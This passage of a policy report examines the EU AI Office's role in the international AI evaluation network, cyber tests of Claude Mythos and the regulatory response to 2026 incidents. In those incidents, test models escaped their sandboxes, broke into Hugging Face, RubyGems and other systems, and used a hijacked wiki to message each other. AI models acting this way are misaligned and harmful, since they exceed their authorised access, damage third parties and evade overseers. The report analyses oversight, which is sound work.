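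The three teams gave two open models 119 hacking exercises, in which an agent has to find hidden text by breaking into a system. They first agreed on common settings and gave the agents ten attempts at each exercise. Then each team changed different settings to see how the results were affected. Staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

Most changes had little effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before stopping led to almost no extra successes, although one of the models often reached the original limit. Five attempts gave nearly as reliable an estimate as ten. When the testers removed a programming tool, the agents often found another way to run the same commands. An office with few staff could use these findings to save time and computing. But the agents tested were fairly weak, and a more capable one might make good use of a larger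 limit.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Seah and colleagues found that a higher temperature hurt Model E but not Model F, while UK AISI's summary swaps the two models. The full report is probably right, because it includes the data and a plausible explanation.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
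| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Unnamed open and closed models |
| Main subjects | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards, hacking | Fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| AI Office's recorded role | None | Comments | Ran hacking tests and analysed results |
| American role | Joint lead | Comments | None |

The United States jointly led the work at first but was absent from it eight months later. It still attended the Vancouver meeting, and the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written and published.

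### A new name and shared advice

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names. The UK became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The release presented better measurement mainly as a way to build trust and encourage people to adopt AI.

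The new focus on measurement was narrower than the Seoul statement, which had also mentioned monitoring harm and incidents. This focus helps the Office because it needs good measurements, and governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to score a test. But it also makes the network a less obvious place to discuss what to do when a test shows that a model is dangerous.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed principles that members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, report their methods and uncertainties, and check records of what the model did for signs that something went wrong. They should also make their main findings understandable to non-specialists. Members had not agreed on how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it, or on how much information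 to share.

They completed their first document on best practice in July, around a meeting in Seoul. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping records. The EU's code of practice requires many companies to use such evaluators, so the Office could use the document to judge whether an evaluator's work is good enough. The document is only guidance, and a company would not break the law by ignoring it.

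UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists papers by three members on the questions left open in February. Singapore wrote about testing complete products, and Canada about what evaluators should publish. France advised evaluators with limited resources to work out first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The Office has no paper on the list, though France's subject would have suited it, since it has more decisions to make about companies than any other member.

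### Was there a plan for who does what?

Within each project, members agreed on who would lead, translate, run the tests and analyse the results. There is much less sign of planning across projects. None of the network's main statements gives a member lasting responsibility for a type of risk or a group of models.

The Commission had hoped for more than the three joint exercises. Before the San Francisco meeting, it wrote that members should "eventually reach a state of complementary testing", which presumably meant that each would test different things and rely on the others for the rest. The exercises helped prepare for that by making results easier to compare, but Adan and colleagues found no further joint test published by October 2026.

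They also recorded what every member did in the three exercises. Singapore and the UK led part of each exercise and ran models every time. The Office ran models once but never led any part of an exercise or designed new tasks. In the third exercise, Kenya designed ten tasks on fraud, which Singapore then ran. The published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, so the Office may have done more than this record shows.

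In 2024, Araujo and colleagues expected the UK and the US to be "upstream in the evaluations pipeline", developing tests that others could use. They were right about the UK, but Singapore was just as important as the UK, and the US did less with each exercise.

The contributions therefore appear to overlap, with the most experienced institutes doing the largest share of the work. The joint statement on risk assessment is the best evidence that the Office has a special role, but it is a single document, and the Office wrote it with the UK. Running tests that others designed is a good way for the Office to learn, but when it investigates a company, it will need a test designed for the particular duty that the company may have broken.

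### Why members cannot share everything

The three joint tests largely avoided the hardest problem, which is sharing information about models that are not yet public. That information would be the most useful to other members, but each body has reasons to keep it to itself. All but one of the models tested had published weights, and nobody needs a company's permission to discuss a model that anyone can download.

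Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, including the Office, to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains under the Act. It can pass such information to regulatory authorities outside the EU if it has a suitable confidentiality agreement with them. But UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is doubtful whether this exception covers them. The Office could presumably still ask a company for permission to share its information.

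An institute depends on companies' goodwill, and Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) warned in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that companies might be less willing to make voluntary agreements if they knew the results would be shared more widely. They also expected governments to hold back results that concern national security. At the San Francisco meeting, the United States announced a taskforce linking its institute with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. The taskforce may have improved the American tests, but it is unlikely to have made the results easier to share abroad.

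The AI Office's membership in the network gives companies another worry, that test findings will reach a regulator. Suppose a company lets UK AISI test an unreleased model, and the testers get it to explain how to attack a hospital's network. The company can fix the problem quietly if the testers tell no one else, but if the Office also hears about it, officials will know exactly which documents to ask for when the model comes out. The company might prefer to avoid the test.

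This worry is more serious for some companies than for others. A signatory to the code of practice will have to report the results to the Office anyway if it releases the model, so it has less to lose if UK AISI passes them on. A company has more to lose if it has not signed, or if it is testing a model it may never release in Europe.

One solution is to let developers decide whether to share their test results. Scale AI, which agreed to develop tests with the American institute, offered developers the chance to test a model once and share the results with the whole network "if desired". This would protect trust, but developers will probably share only the good results.

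### Proposals for what to share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. The proposal is to check whether any information that would be useful to others includes a company's secrets, and whether it could help someone build a more powerful model or misuse one if it leaked.

If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share it by default. Thurnherr puts evaluation software, testing standards, definitions of an AI incident, and advice on running an institute in this group. If either answer is clearly yes, as with access to an unreleased model or test results from before its release, they should not share it with the whole network, although they might still share it with a trusted ally.

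The cases in between are the hardest. A detailed description of how to get dangerous answers out of a model would help other institutes test for them but would also help criminals. Results from a test before release become less sensitive once the model is public, but the company may still object to sharing them. Thurnherr would decide such cases one by one.

Sharing too much is also risky, even if nothing leaks. If every institute uses the same tests, they will all miss the same dangers. In the network's first exercise, the three teams discovered the faults in their methods only by comparing results that differed.

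Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested a secure channel for confidential information, like the one financial crime investigators use across borders. They also thought that members might share methods for testing national security risks only with governments that already exchange intelligence. The UK and the US do so, but the Commission is not part of their arrangement. The Office would then learn less from the network about the most dangerous capabilities than UK AISI and CAISI learn from each other.

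The network's publications so far, such as software, methods and general advice, fall mostly into Thurnherr's safest group. They have been useful, but the Office cannot learn anything from them about a model that a company is about to release.

### Brussels, London and Washington

The UK and the US signed an agreement on AI safety in April 2024, before the network existed, and their institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. The AI Office had looser contacts with the American institute. By March 2025, these had mainly consisted of "technical dialogues" and the network's first meeting, according to Thurnherr and colleagues.

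In the same policy brief, they suggested how the Office and UK AISI could work together. For each task, the two bodies would choose one of four levels of engagement:

| Level | What it means | Suggested uses |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Staff solve a problem together | Standards, preparing for summits, joint tests of released models |
| Coordination | Each adapts its work to the other's | Agreeing who evaluates which systems, making results comparable |
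| Communication | Each informs the other without expecting it to change anything | Incident reports, monitoring of risks |
| Separation | Each works alone | Tests that need secret information or special access |

They thought that much of the work on evaluations would benefit from coordination. UK AISI could develop new methods and study the most advanced capabilities, while the AI Office could turn these methods into standard procedures and support independent evaluators. UK AISI had already made much progress on tests for chemical and biological weapons risks, which the AI Office and companies could use to check compliance with the AI Act.

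This division is sensible because it matches what each body is good at, but it would also make the Office dependent on British priorities. If ministers in London cut spending on testing for biological weapons, the Office would have to find another supplier or quickly build its own expertise.

The brief also raised the possibility that each body could recognise the other's results. That would save companies from repeating the same tests, but it would be harder for the Office than for UK AISI. An institute can accept a result because it trusts the people who produced it, but the Office would also need the evidence behind it in case the company challenged the result.

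Thurnherr and colleagues recommended a memorandum of understanding between the two bodies as a starting point. They also proposed paying for researchers to spend time in both offices. A few people had already moved between them, but they did so by changing jobs, which gives one body staff that the other loses.

The July 2025 hacking tests came close to the collaboration they had in mind. The Office and UK AISI ran the same exercises with the same settings and divided the analysis between them. Both were still members of the network when it met in Seoul a year later. So was the United States, although CAISI had not taken part in the tests, so all three had at least one regular place to talk.

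## Who got access to Claude Mythos in spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that it did not plan to release the model to the public. The Commission had a law for models like this but could not enforce it until August, so in the spring it had to ask for access, as the institutes did.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
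|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, which UK AISI has already tested |
| 14 April | Politico reports that CAISI is testing it |
| 6 May | The head of the AI Office tells members of the European Parliament that the Office has no access |
| 11 May | The Commission welcomes OpenAI's offer of a different hacking model |
| 13 May | UK AISI publishes results for a newer version of Mythos |
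| 28 or 29 May | Commission officials visit Anthropic in San Francisco |
| 1 June | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirms that Anthropic has offered it access |
| 12 June | US export controls stop foreigners from using Mythos 5, the next version |
| 30 June | The US lifts the controls, but ENISA still has no access |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

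### What Mythos could do

Mythos is a general-purpose model. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the model's hacking skills to its general ability to write code and reason. Within a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

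The maker of a program can repair a flaw like this, but an attacker who finds it first can use it against every bank or hospital that runs the program. Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before other companies had similar models. Most of the partners were American. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that European banks were among the most alarmed, because they depend on ageing software and because the top American banks already had the model.

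Some experts were calmer. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, expected a few painful years but no "doomsday". By June, Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026) described the early fears as apparently overstated.

### The British test

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos on 24 February. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that outside testers, including government organisations, had examined it for the four risks that every signatory of the EU's code of practice has to assess. Anthropic did not name the governments in that passage, but Dubois and Murgia (2026), in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, reported in the Financial Times that UK AISI had evaluated the model before its rollout. UK AISI worked under its voluntary arrangement with Anthropic, probably in the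 six weeks before the announcement.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, describes two kinds of test. One was a set of separate hacking exercises like those the international network had used in 2025. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos did not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack a power station.

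The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, and said it could not tell how the model would perform against good defences. But the model was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker willing to spend more might get further.

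*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could be partly luck. The industrial result is stronger evidence of progress because no model had finished that simulation before. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* adds that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the pace UK AISI had estimated in February, when it said AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

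### The American test

Much less is known about CAISI's work. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) cited a Politico report, which Reuters could not confirm at the time, that CAISI was testing the model's hacking skills even though President Trump had banned federal agencies from working with Anthropic. CAISI does not appear to have published any results for Mythos Preview. In June, US senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

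Access within the American government was uneven too. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency was using Mythos in April, but CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, did not have it. Anthropic had only briefed CISA on what the model could do.

### Brussels asks, and OpenAI offers

It is unclear when the Commission first asked for access to the model. On 5 May the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said officials had met Anthropic and were analysing what the model meant for EU policy (Singh, 2026, *European Commission in talks with Anthropic on Mythos*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said there had been "four or five meetings" by the following Monday. Schaefer reported that the Commission had by then been trying to get access for weeks.

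The European Parliament's internal market committee discussed the model on 6 May. Anthropic declined the committee's invitation because of the short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told the committee that talks with the company had not led to access, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She also said the Office's analysis had found "significant capabilities". Without access to the model, the Office presumably based that analysis on what Anthropic, UK AISI and others had published or told it.

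Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen in May to demand access for ENISA. Anthropic attended a hearing on 14 July, but SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation* reports that the company sent a technical employee who had joined in April instead of the head of public policy the members had requested.

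In May, OpenAI offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that, like Mythos, can find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now handles OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer in a letter. The offer was part of a plan that covered the AI Office, national governments and European businesses, and included briefings by OpenAI's engineers. Osborne said that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

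Accounts differ on how soon the Commission got access after OpenAI's offer. LaCasse described talks, while PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the Commission received access in May. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to look helpful while its rival was under attack, but its offer makes it harder to argue that no American company could give the AI Office a model of this kind before August. There is no public sign that the Office published an evaluation of the model.

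### The offer to ENISA

Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to ask in person for access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the group of organisations using the model to repair software. Regnier attributed this to the Commission's "strong bilateral co-operation" with the company. Anthropic declined to comment.

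This was only an agreement in principle. An ENISA spokesperson told the Financial Times that the conditions were still open, and people familiar with the talks said one of them was how much access Anthropic would get to the EU's systems while ENISA used the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published the next day, announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, each of which would first have to meet the company's security requirements.

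ENISA also has a different role from UK AISI. It helps the EU defend itself against hackers, and it cannot investigate AI companies under the AI Act. UK AISI received Mythos to measure how dangerous it was, whereas Glasswing partners received it to find security flaws in software. Regnier nevertheless said access would help give "a clear picture of the potential risks". ENISA supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit, so some of what it learns could reach the AI Office.

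The US government then imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and the related but more restricted Fable 5 after a demonstration that users could get around their safeguards, according to the America First Policy Institute. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, so Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. The company objected that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, as Fortune (2026) reported.

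The government lifted the controls after 18 days, but at first only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. On 1 July the Commission admitted that Anthropic's invitation had not "concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, and then only for defensive purposes. By contrast, it got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

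### Why did it take so long?

The Commission had no power to compel Anthropic before 2 August, and both Sioli and Regnier pointed to that date when lawmakers and journalists pressed them in May. But UK AISI had no such power either, and it got the model first. The lack of power made it possible for Anthropic to keep the Commission waiting, but doesn't explain why Anthropic did so. The Commission got access more than five weeks after its powers began, and attributed this to "constructive collaboration". The prospect of a formal demand may have helped, but neither side has said so.

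There is better evidence of American influence, especially after 12 June, when export controls made it illegal for Anthropic to give ENISA the new model. The evidence for earlier months comes mainly from anonymous sources. At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cites concerns about security and computing capacity. CNBC's sources, cited by PPC Land, said Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed Washington's permission, and that the administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but its June announcement says the expansion followed "close collaboration" with the US government, among others.

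This explanation doesn't easily account for Britain's existing access to Mythos or OpenAI's offer of its hacking model to Brussels in May. Timing may explain Britain's access, since UK AISI tested Mythos before the White House was known to object. OpenAI's offer is harder to explain, although by late June the company was also limiting a new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request.

Anthropic publicly cited security as its reason for restricting Mythos to a small group, and security also contributed to the later delay. A source close to the talks told Agence Europe that the European side still had to set up a framework for "secure access" (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The Commission and ENISA are working on a secure testing platform, which they do not expect to be ready until the end of 2026.

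It is less certain that Anthropic doubted the AI Office's technical ability. Politico reported in April that some of the Office's own officials thought it was understaffed. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called the Office "an unknown quantity" and said that UK AISI had a proven track record. Anthropic had good reason to agree about UK AISI. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes found weaknesses in its safeguards, some of them before it released earlier models. Familiarity might also explain why CAISI had Mythos in April when CISA did not. But Anthropic has never publicly called the Office incapable, and OpenAI was willing to work with the Office's staff.

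The idea that Anthropic was wary of a regulator is mostly conjecture. A company might reasonably prefer ENISA, which cannot fine it, to an Office that soon could. Law suspected that Anthropic wanted to avoid "bureaucratic drag". However, Anthropic had signed the code of practice, so it had already agreed to give the Office its test results for models it put on the EU market. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Financial Times in April that he wanted allied governments to have the technology.

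Events in September weaken this explanation further, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, which cannot fine anyone. According to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and British officials suspected that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic did not explain its decision. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, even though that model too was restricted to American organisations. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

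## The Office's first use of its powers, July to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its AI models had left the closed environments where it was testing them and got into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's reached three organisations. In September Google disclosed a similar case from its own testing, involving three companies.

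The AI Office gained its powers to investigate and fine on 2 August, days after the July disclosures, so the incidents disclosed in July became the first test of those powers. They are an awkward test because the AI Act exempts much of what a company does with a model before releasing it.

### Who told Brussels?

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose model was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), and Anthropic reported its incidents on 30 July. The next day, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission privately before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

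Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, gave a very different account. He complained that the EU had learned about Hugging Face from a company blog post and called on the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

The evidence favours the Commission on whether the companies contacted it in advance. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also write that OpenAI disclosed the incident to both the Office and the public. But the official did not say how far in advance the contact took place. A call a few hours before a blog post would fit the official's words but would have been of little use. Benifei may also have been describing how he himself found out, since a company that tells the Commission does not necessarily tell Parliament.

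His broader complaint holds either way, because the Commission depended on the companies for information. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, pointed out that almost all public knowledge of the Hugging Face incident came from the company responsible for it.

### The wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI's reporting of two earlier incidents was less consistent. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to leave messages for one another. In May, its agents reached RubyGems, a public software registry. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that Ruby Central, which runs the registry, had to remove over 500 malicious files and block new accounts for four days.

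In September, independent security researchers revealed OpenAI's part in the RubyGems incident and said its agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the registry, but said they did so only for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

On 7 September Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that he would not say when the company filed it. The date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

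OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares the episode with the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and messages on an abandoned website hardly amount to serious damage to property. Hennis suggests that OpenAI might have reported anyway because, under the code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and because the company had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more.

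A Commission spokesperson said in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, though the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* took this as a sign that OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly. The same article says that OpenAI did not report the wiki either, which conflicts with what Regnier had confirmed 11 days earlier. Regnier's statement is the better evidence, though OpenAI may have filed its wiki report only after the episode became public.

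If OpenAI did report the wiki, a narrow interpretation of the law does not explain its choices, because RubyGems looks more serious. OpenAI may not have known in time what its agents had done with RubyGems. In September it was still investigating how its agents had behaved during training. Not knowing would be a poor excuse under the code, which requires signatories to look for incidents as well as report them.

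It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke a rule over RubyGems. The Act does not say exactly how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported, as Euractiv acknowledged. Under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach requires a first report within five days. Whether the RubyGems incident was such a breach depends partly on the claim that OpenAI says it cannot confirm.

### The requests of 24 August

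From August, outsiders also had more ways to report problems to the Office. Besides the channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on a model, the Office opened a complaint tool that anyone can use to report a suspected breach within its responsibility.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Reports differ on who received them. A Commission spokesman said they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). But Henna Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Probably fewer than 30 companies make such models.

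The two statements are consistent if the Commission sent different questions to different companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) separates the questions about safety from those to providers that had not published a summary of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The figure of 30 therefore probably covers every company that received a request, while only a smaller group had to answer the safety questions. GRIP's headline, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, combines the two subjects, so readers could easily assume that every company received both sets of questions.

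| Sent in 2026 | Recipients | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| August | Providers of general-purpose models, including some that had not published a training-data summary | Training data and other basic duties |
| August | Providers of the most advanced models | Security, independent outside testing, monitoring after release |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The summer's incidents and whether they affected organisations in the EU |
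| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes in safety practices, difficulty of monitoring new models |

In its security questions, the Office asked companies, among other things, whether they run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. This suggests that the Office already considered companies' test environments to be within its remit, although lawyers disagree about whether they are. Because it asked every leading developer, the Office could also compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautions with those of companies that had not reported any incidents.

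Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the requests were "a necessary first step" but would not be enough to enforce the Act. He is right, but the Office would have been unwise to begin with anything stronger. It usually needs documents to tell whether a company has breached a duty, and a company could challenge a Commission order based on newspaper reports.

### More questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

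On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models. According to the European Commission, the experts also discussed AI systems that help develop their own successors, and how well people can monitor what models are doing.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. This was the first known time the Office had used this power to get what voluntary cooperation had not provided.

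Virkkunen spoke in Dublin the same day about requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) presents her speech as the announcement of the new requests. But Constantin points out that she did not name either company, and the subjects she listed match the August questions. A Commission spokesperson gave better confirmation in December, saying that the Commission had received replies from both companies.

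According to people familiar with the matter, the Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. The location matters because Article 55 concerns systemic risks in the EU. If every affected organisation were American, a company could argue that the Commission was acting outside its jurisdiction. The Commission could answer that a model able to break into computers in the US could also have broken into computers in the EU.

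In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. Asking for the number of incidents was sensible after RubyGems, which had come to light only because outsiders found it. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor. This question went beyond the summer's events, because it concerns whether a company would notice the next incident.

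### Formal cases in December or January

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. It had not announced a case by 6 December.

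Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The timing could complicate such a case, because the incidents that prompted the questions happened before the Commission gained the power to issue fines on 2 August 2026. The companies' duties already applied, but a company might argue that the Commission cannot punish it for conduct before that date. OpenAI and Anthropic could also cite the Commission's promise to treat signatories of the code as acting in good faith during the first year.

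The Commission would have a stronger case over anything that happened after 2 August, such as a misleading answer to a request or a failure to reassess the risks after the incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies are keeping their commitments in the code. Those include reassessing risks after serious incidents and introducing new safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable.

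Pandit was less optimistic about the power to take a model off the market, although he considers it one of the Act's strongest tools. A company can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has switched off the model and now uses another. He thought working out how to prevent the next incident was more important, for example by restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. This would cost the company less than a recall and would deal directly with what went wrong in the summer.

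### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they go on the market or into service. Such work must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

This exemption makes sense because developers need to find out what a model can do before they release it, and some of the tests are risky. A company that could face a large fine for an accident in a safety test might run fewer tests.

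Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty because the Act exempts testing before release. According to Uuk, the New York Times described it as a murky area for enforcement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market", which are hard to apply to a model that has not officially entered the market but has interacted with real systems.

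The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until the provider retires it.

Parts of the Act support the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. A provider also has to notify the Commission once it knows that a model's training will pass the computing threshold, which may be months before release. It would be strange to require notice that early if the law did not apply to the model until its release.

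But a company could answer that these duties concern only models that eventually reach the EU market. It would then have to show, by the time of release, that it had dealt with the risks of development. If it never released the model, the duties would not apply. This reading fits the wording of the exemption, but it leaves out the models that a company considers too dangerous to release.

OpenAI's position is weaker than this dispute suggests, because only one of its two models involved in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance pointed out. The exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, so it is hard to see how it could cover a new test of a model that people can already buy.

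OpenAI might reply that the unreleased model caused the damage, or that the version of Sol in the test differed from the one on sale. The Commission would need detailed records to judge either claim, which is another reason to ask for more than the companies had offered. The same argument applies to Anthropic only if its models were on the EU market when it tested them.

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That describes a company deliberately trying out a product. The words about real-world testing look helpful to the Commission because the models did end up in real systems, but nobody intended them to get there.

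Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that a future incident might not be if it involves only an unreleased model, however serious the damage. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel that advises the Office, so the Office has presumably heard the argument. If Bastians and Herbosch are right, the Commission could win a case against OpenAI without settling whether companies must report incidents of that kind to the Office.

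Researchers have also criticised the exemptions from the other direction. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often fails to account for how AI research works. The rules could therefore be too strict for a university group that publishes a modest model, while being too lenient for a company that tests a dangerous one in private. A rule based on what a model can do, rather than on whether it is for sale, would probably suit both cases better, but it would require new legislation.

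Other laws may cover some of the damage. Gori mentioned the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He said this raises the question, for AI, of whether it is enough that a company didn't want an accident or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The Office's November questions about changes in security fit the second approach.

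### What the institutes did

UK AISI and CAISI do not appear to have published an investigation of the summer's incidents, and neither could have required OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over records. In the United States, companies did not have to report this kind of incident to the government. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that this is a reason for better rules on sharing information. Anything the two institutes learned beyond the public accounts probably came from a company that chose to tell them.

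The UK and US institutes may well have helped in private. Both have arrangements to test these companies' models, and UK AISI had spent the spring measuring how well such models could attack simulated networks. A developer that wanted to know whether its new precautions worked would have had good reason to ask them for help.

Institutes could use this kind of work to check claims that the Commission cannot check through its requests. Suppose a company tells the Office that it has rebuilt its test environment and that models can no longer get out. The company may be honest but wrong. An institute's engineers could put a capable model into the new environment, give it a reason to leave, and watch what happens. They could then repeat the test with a stronger model.

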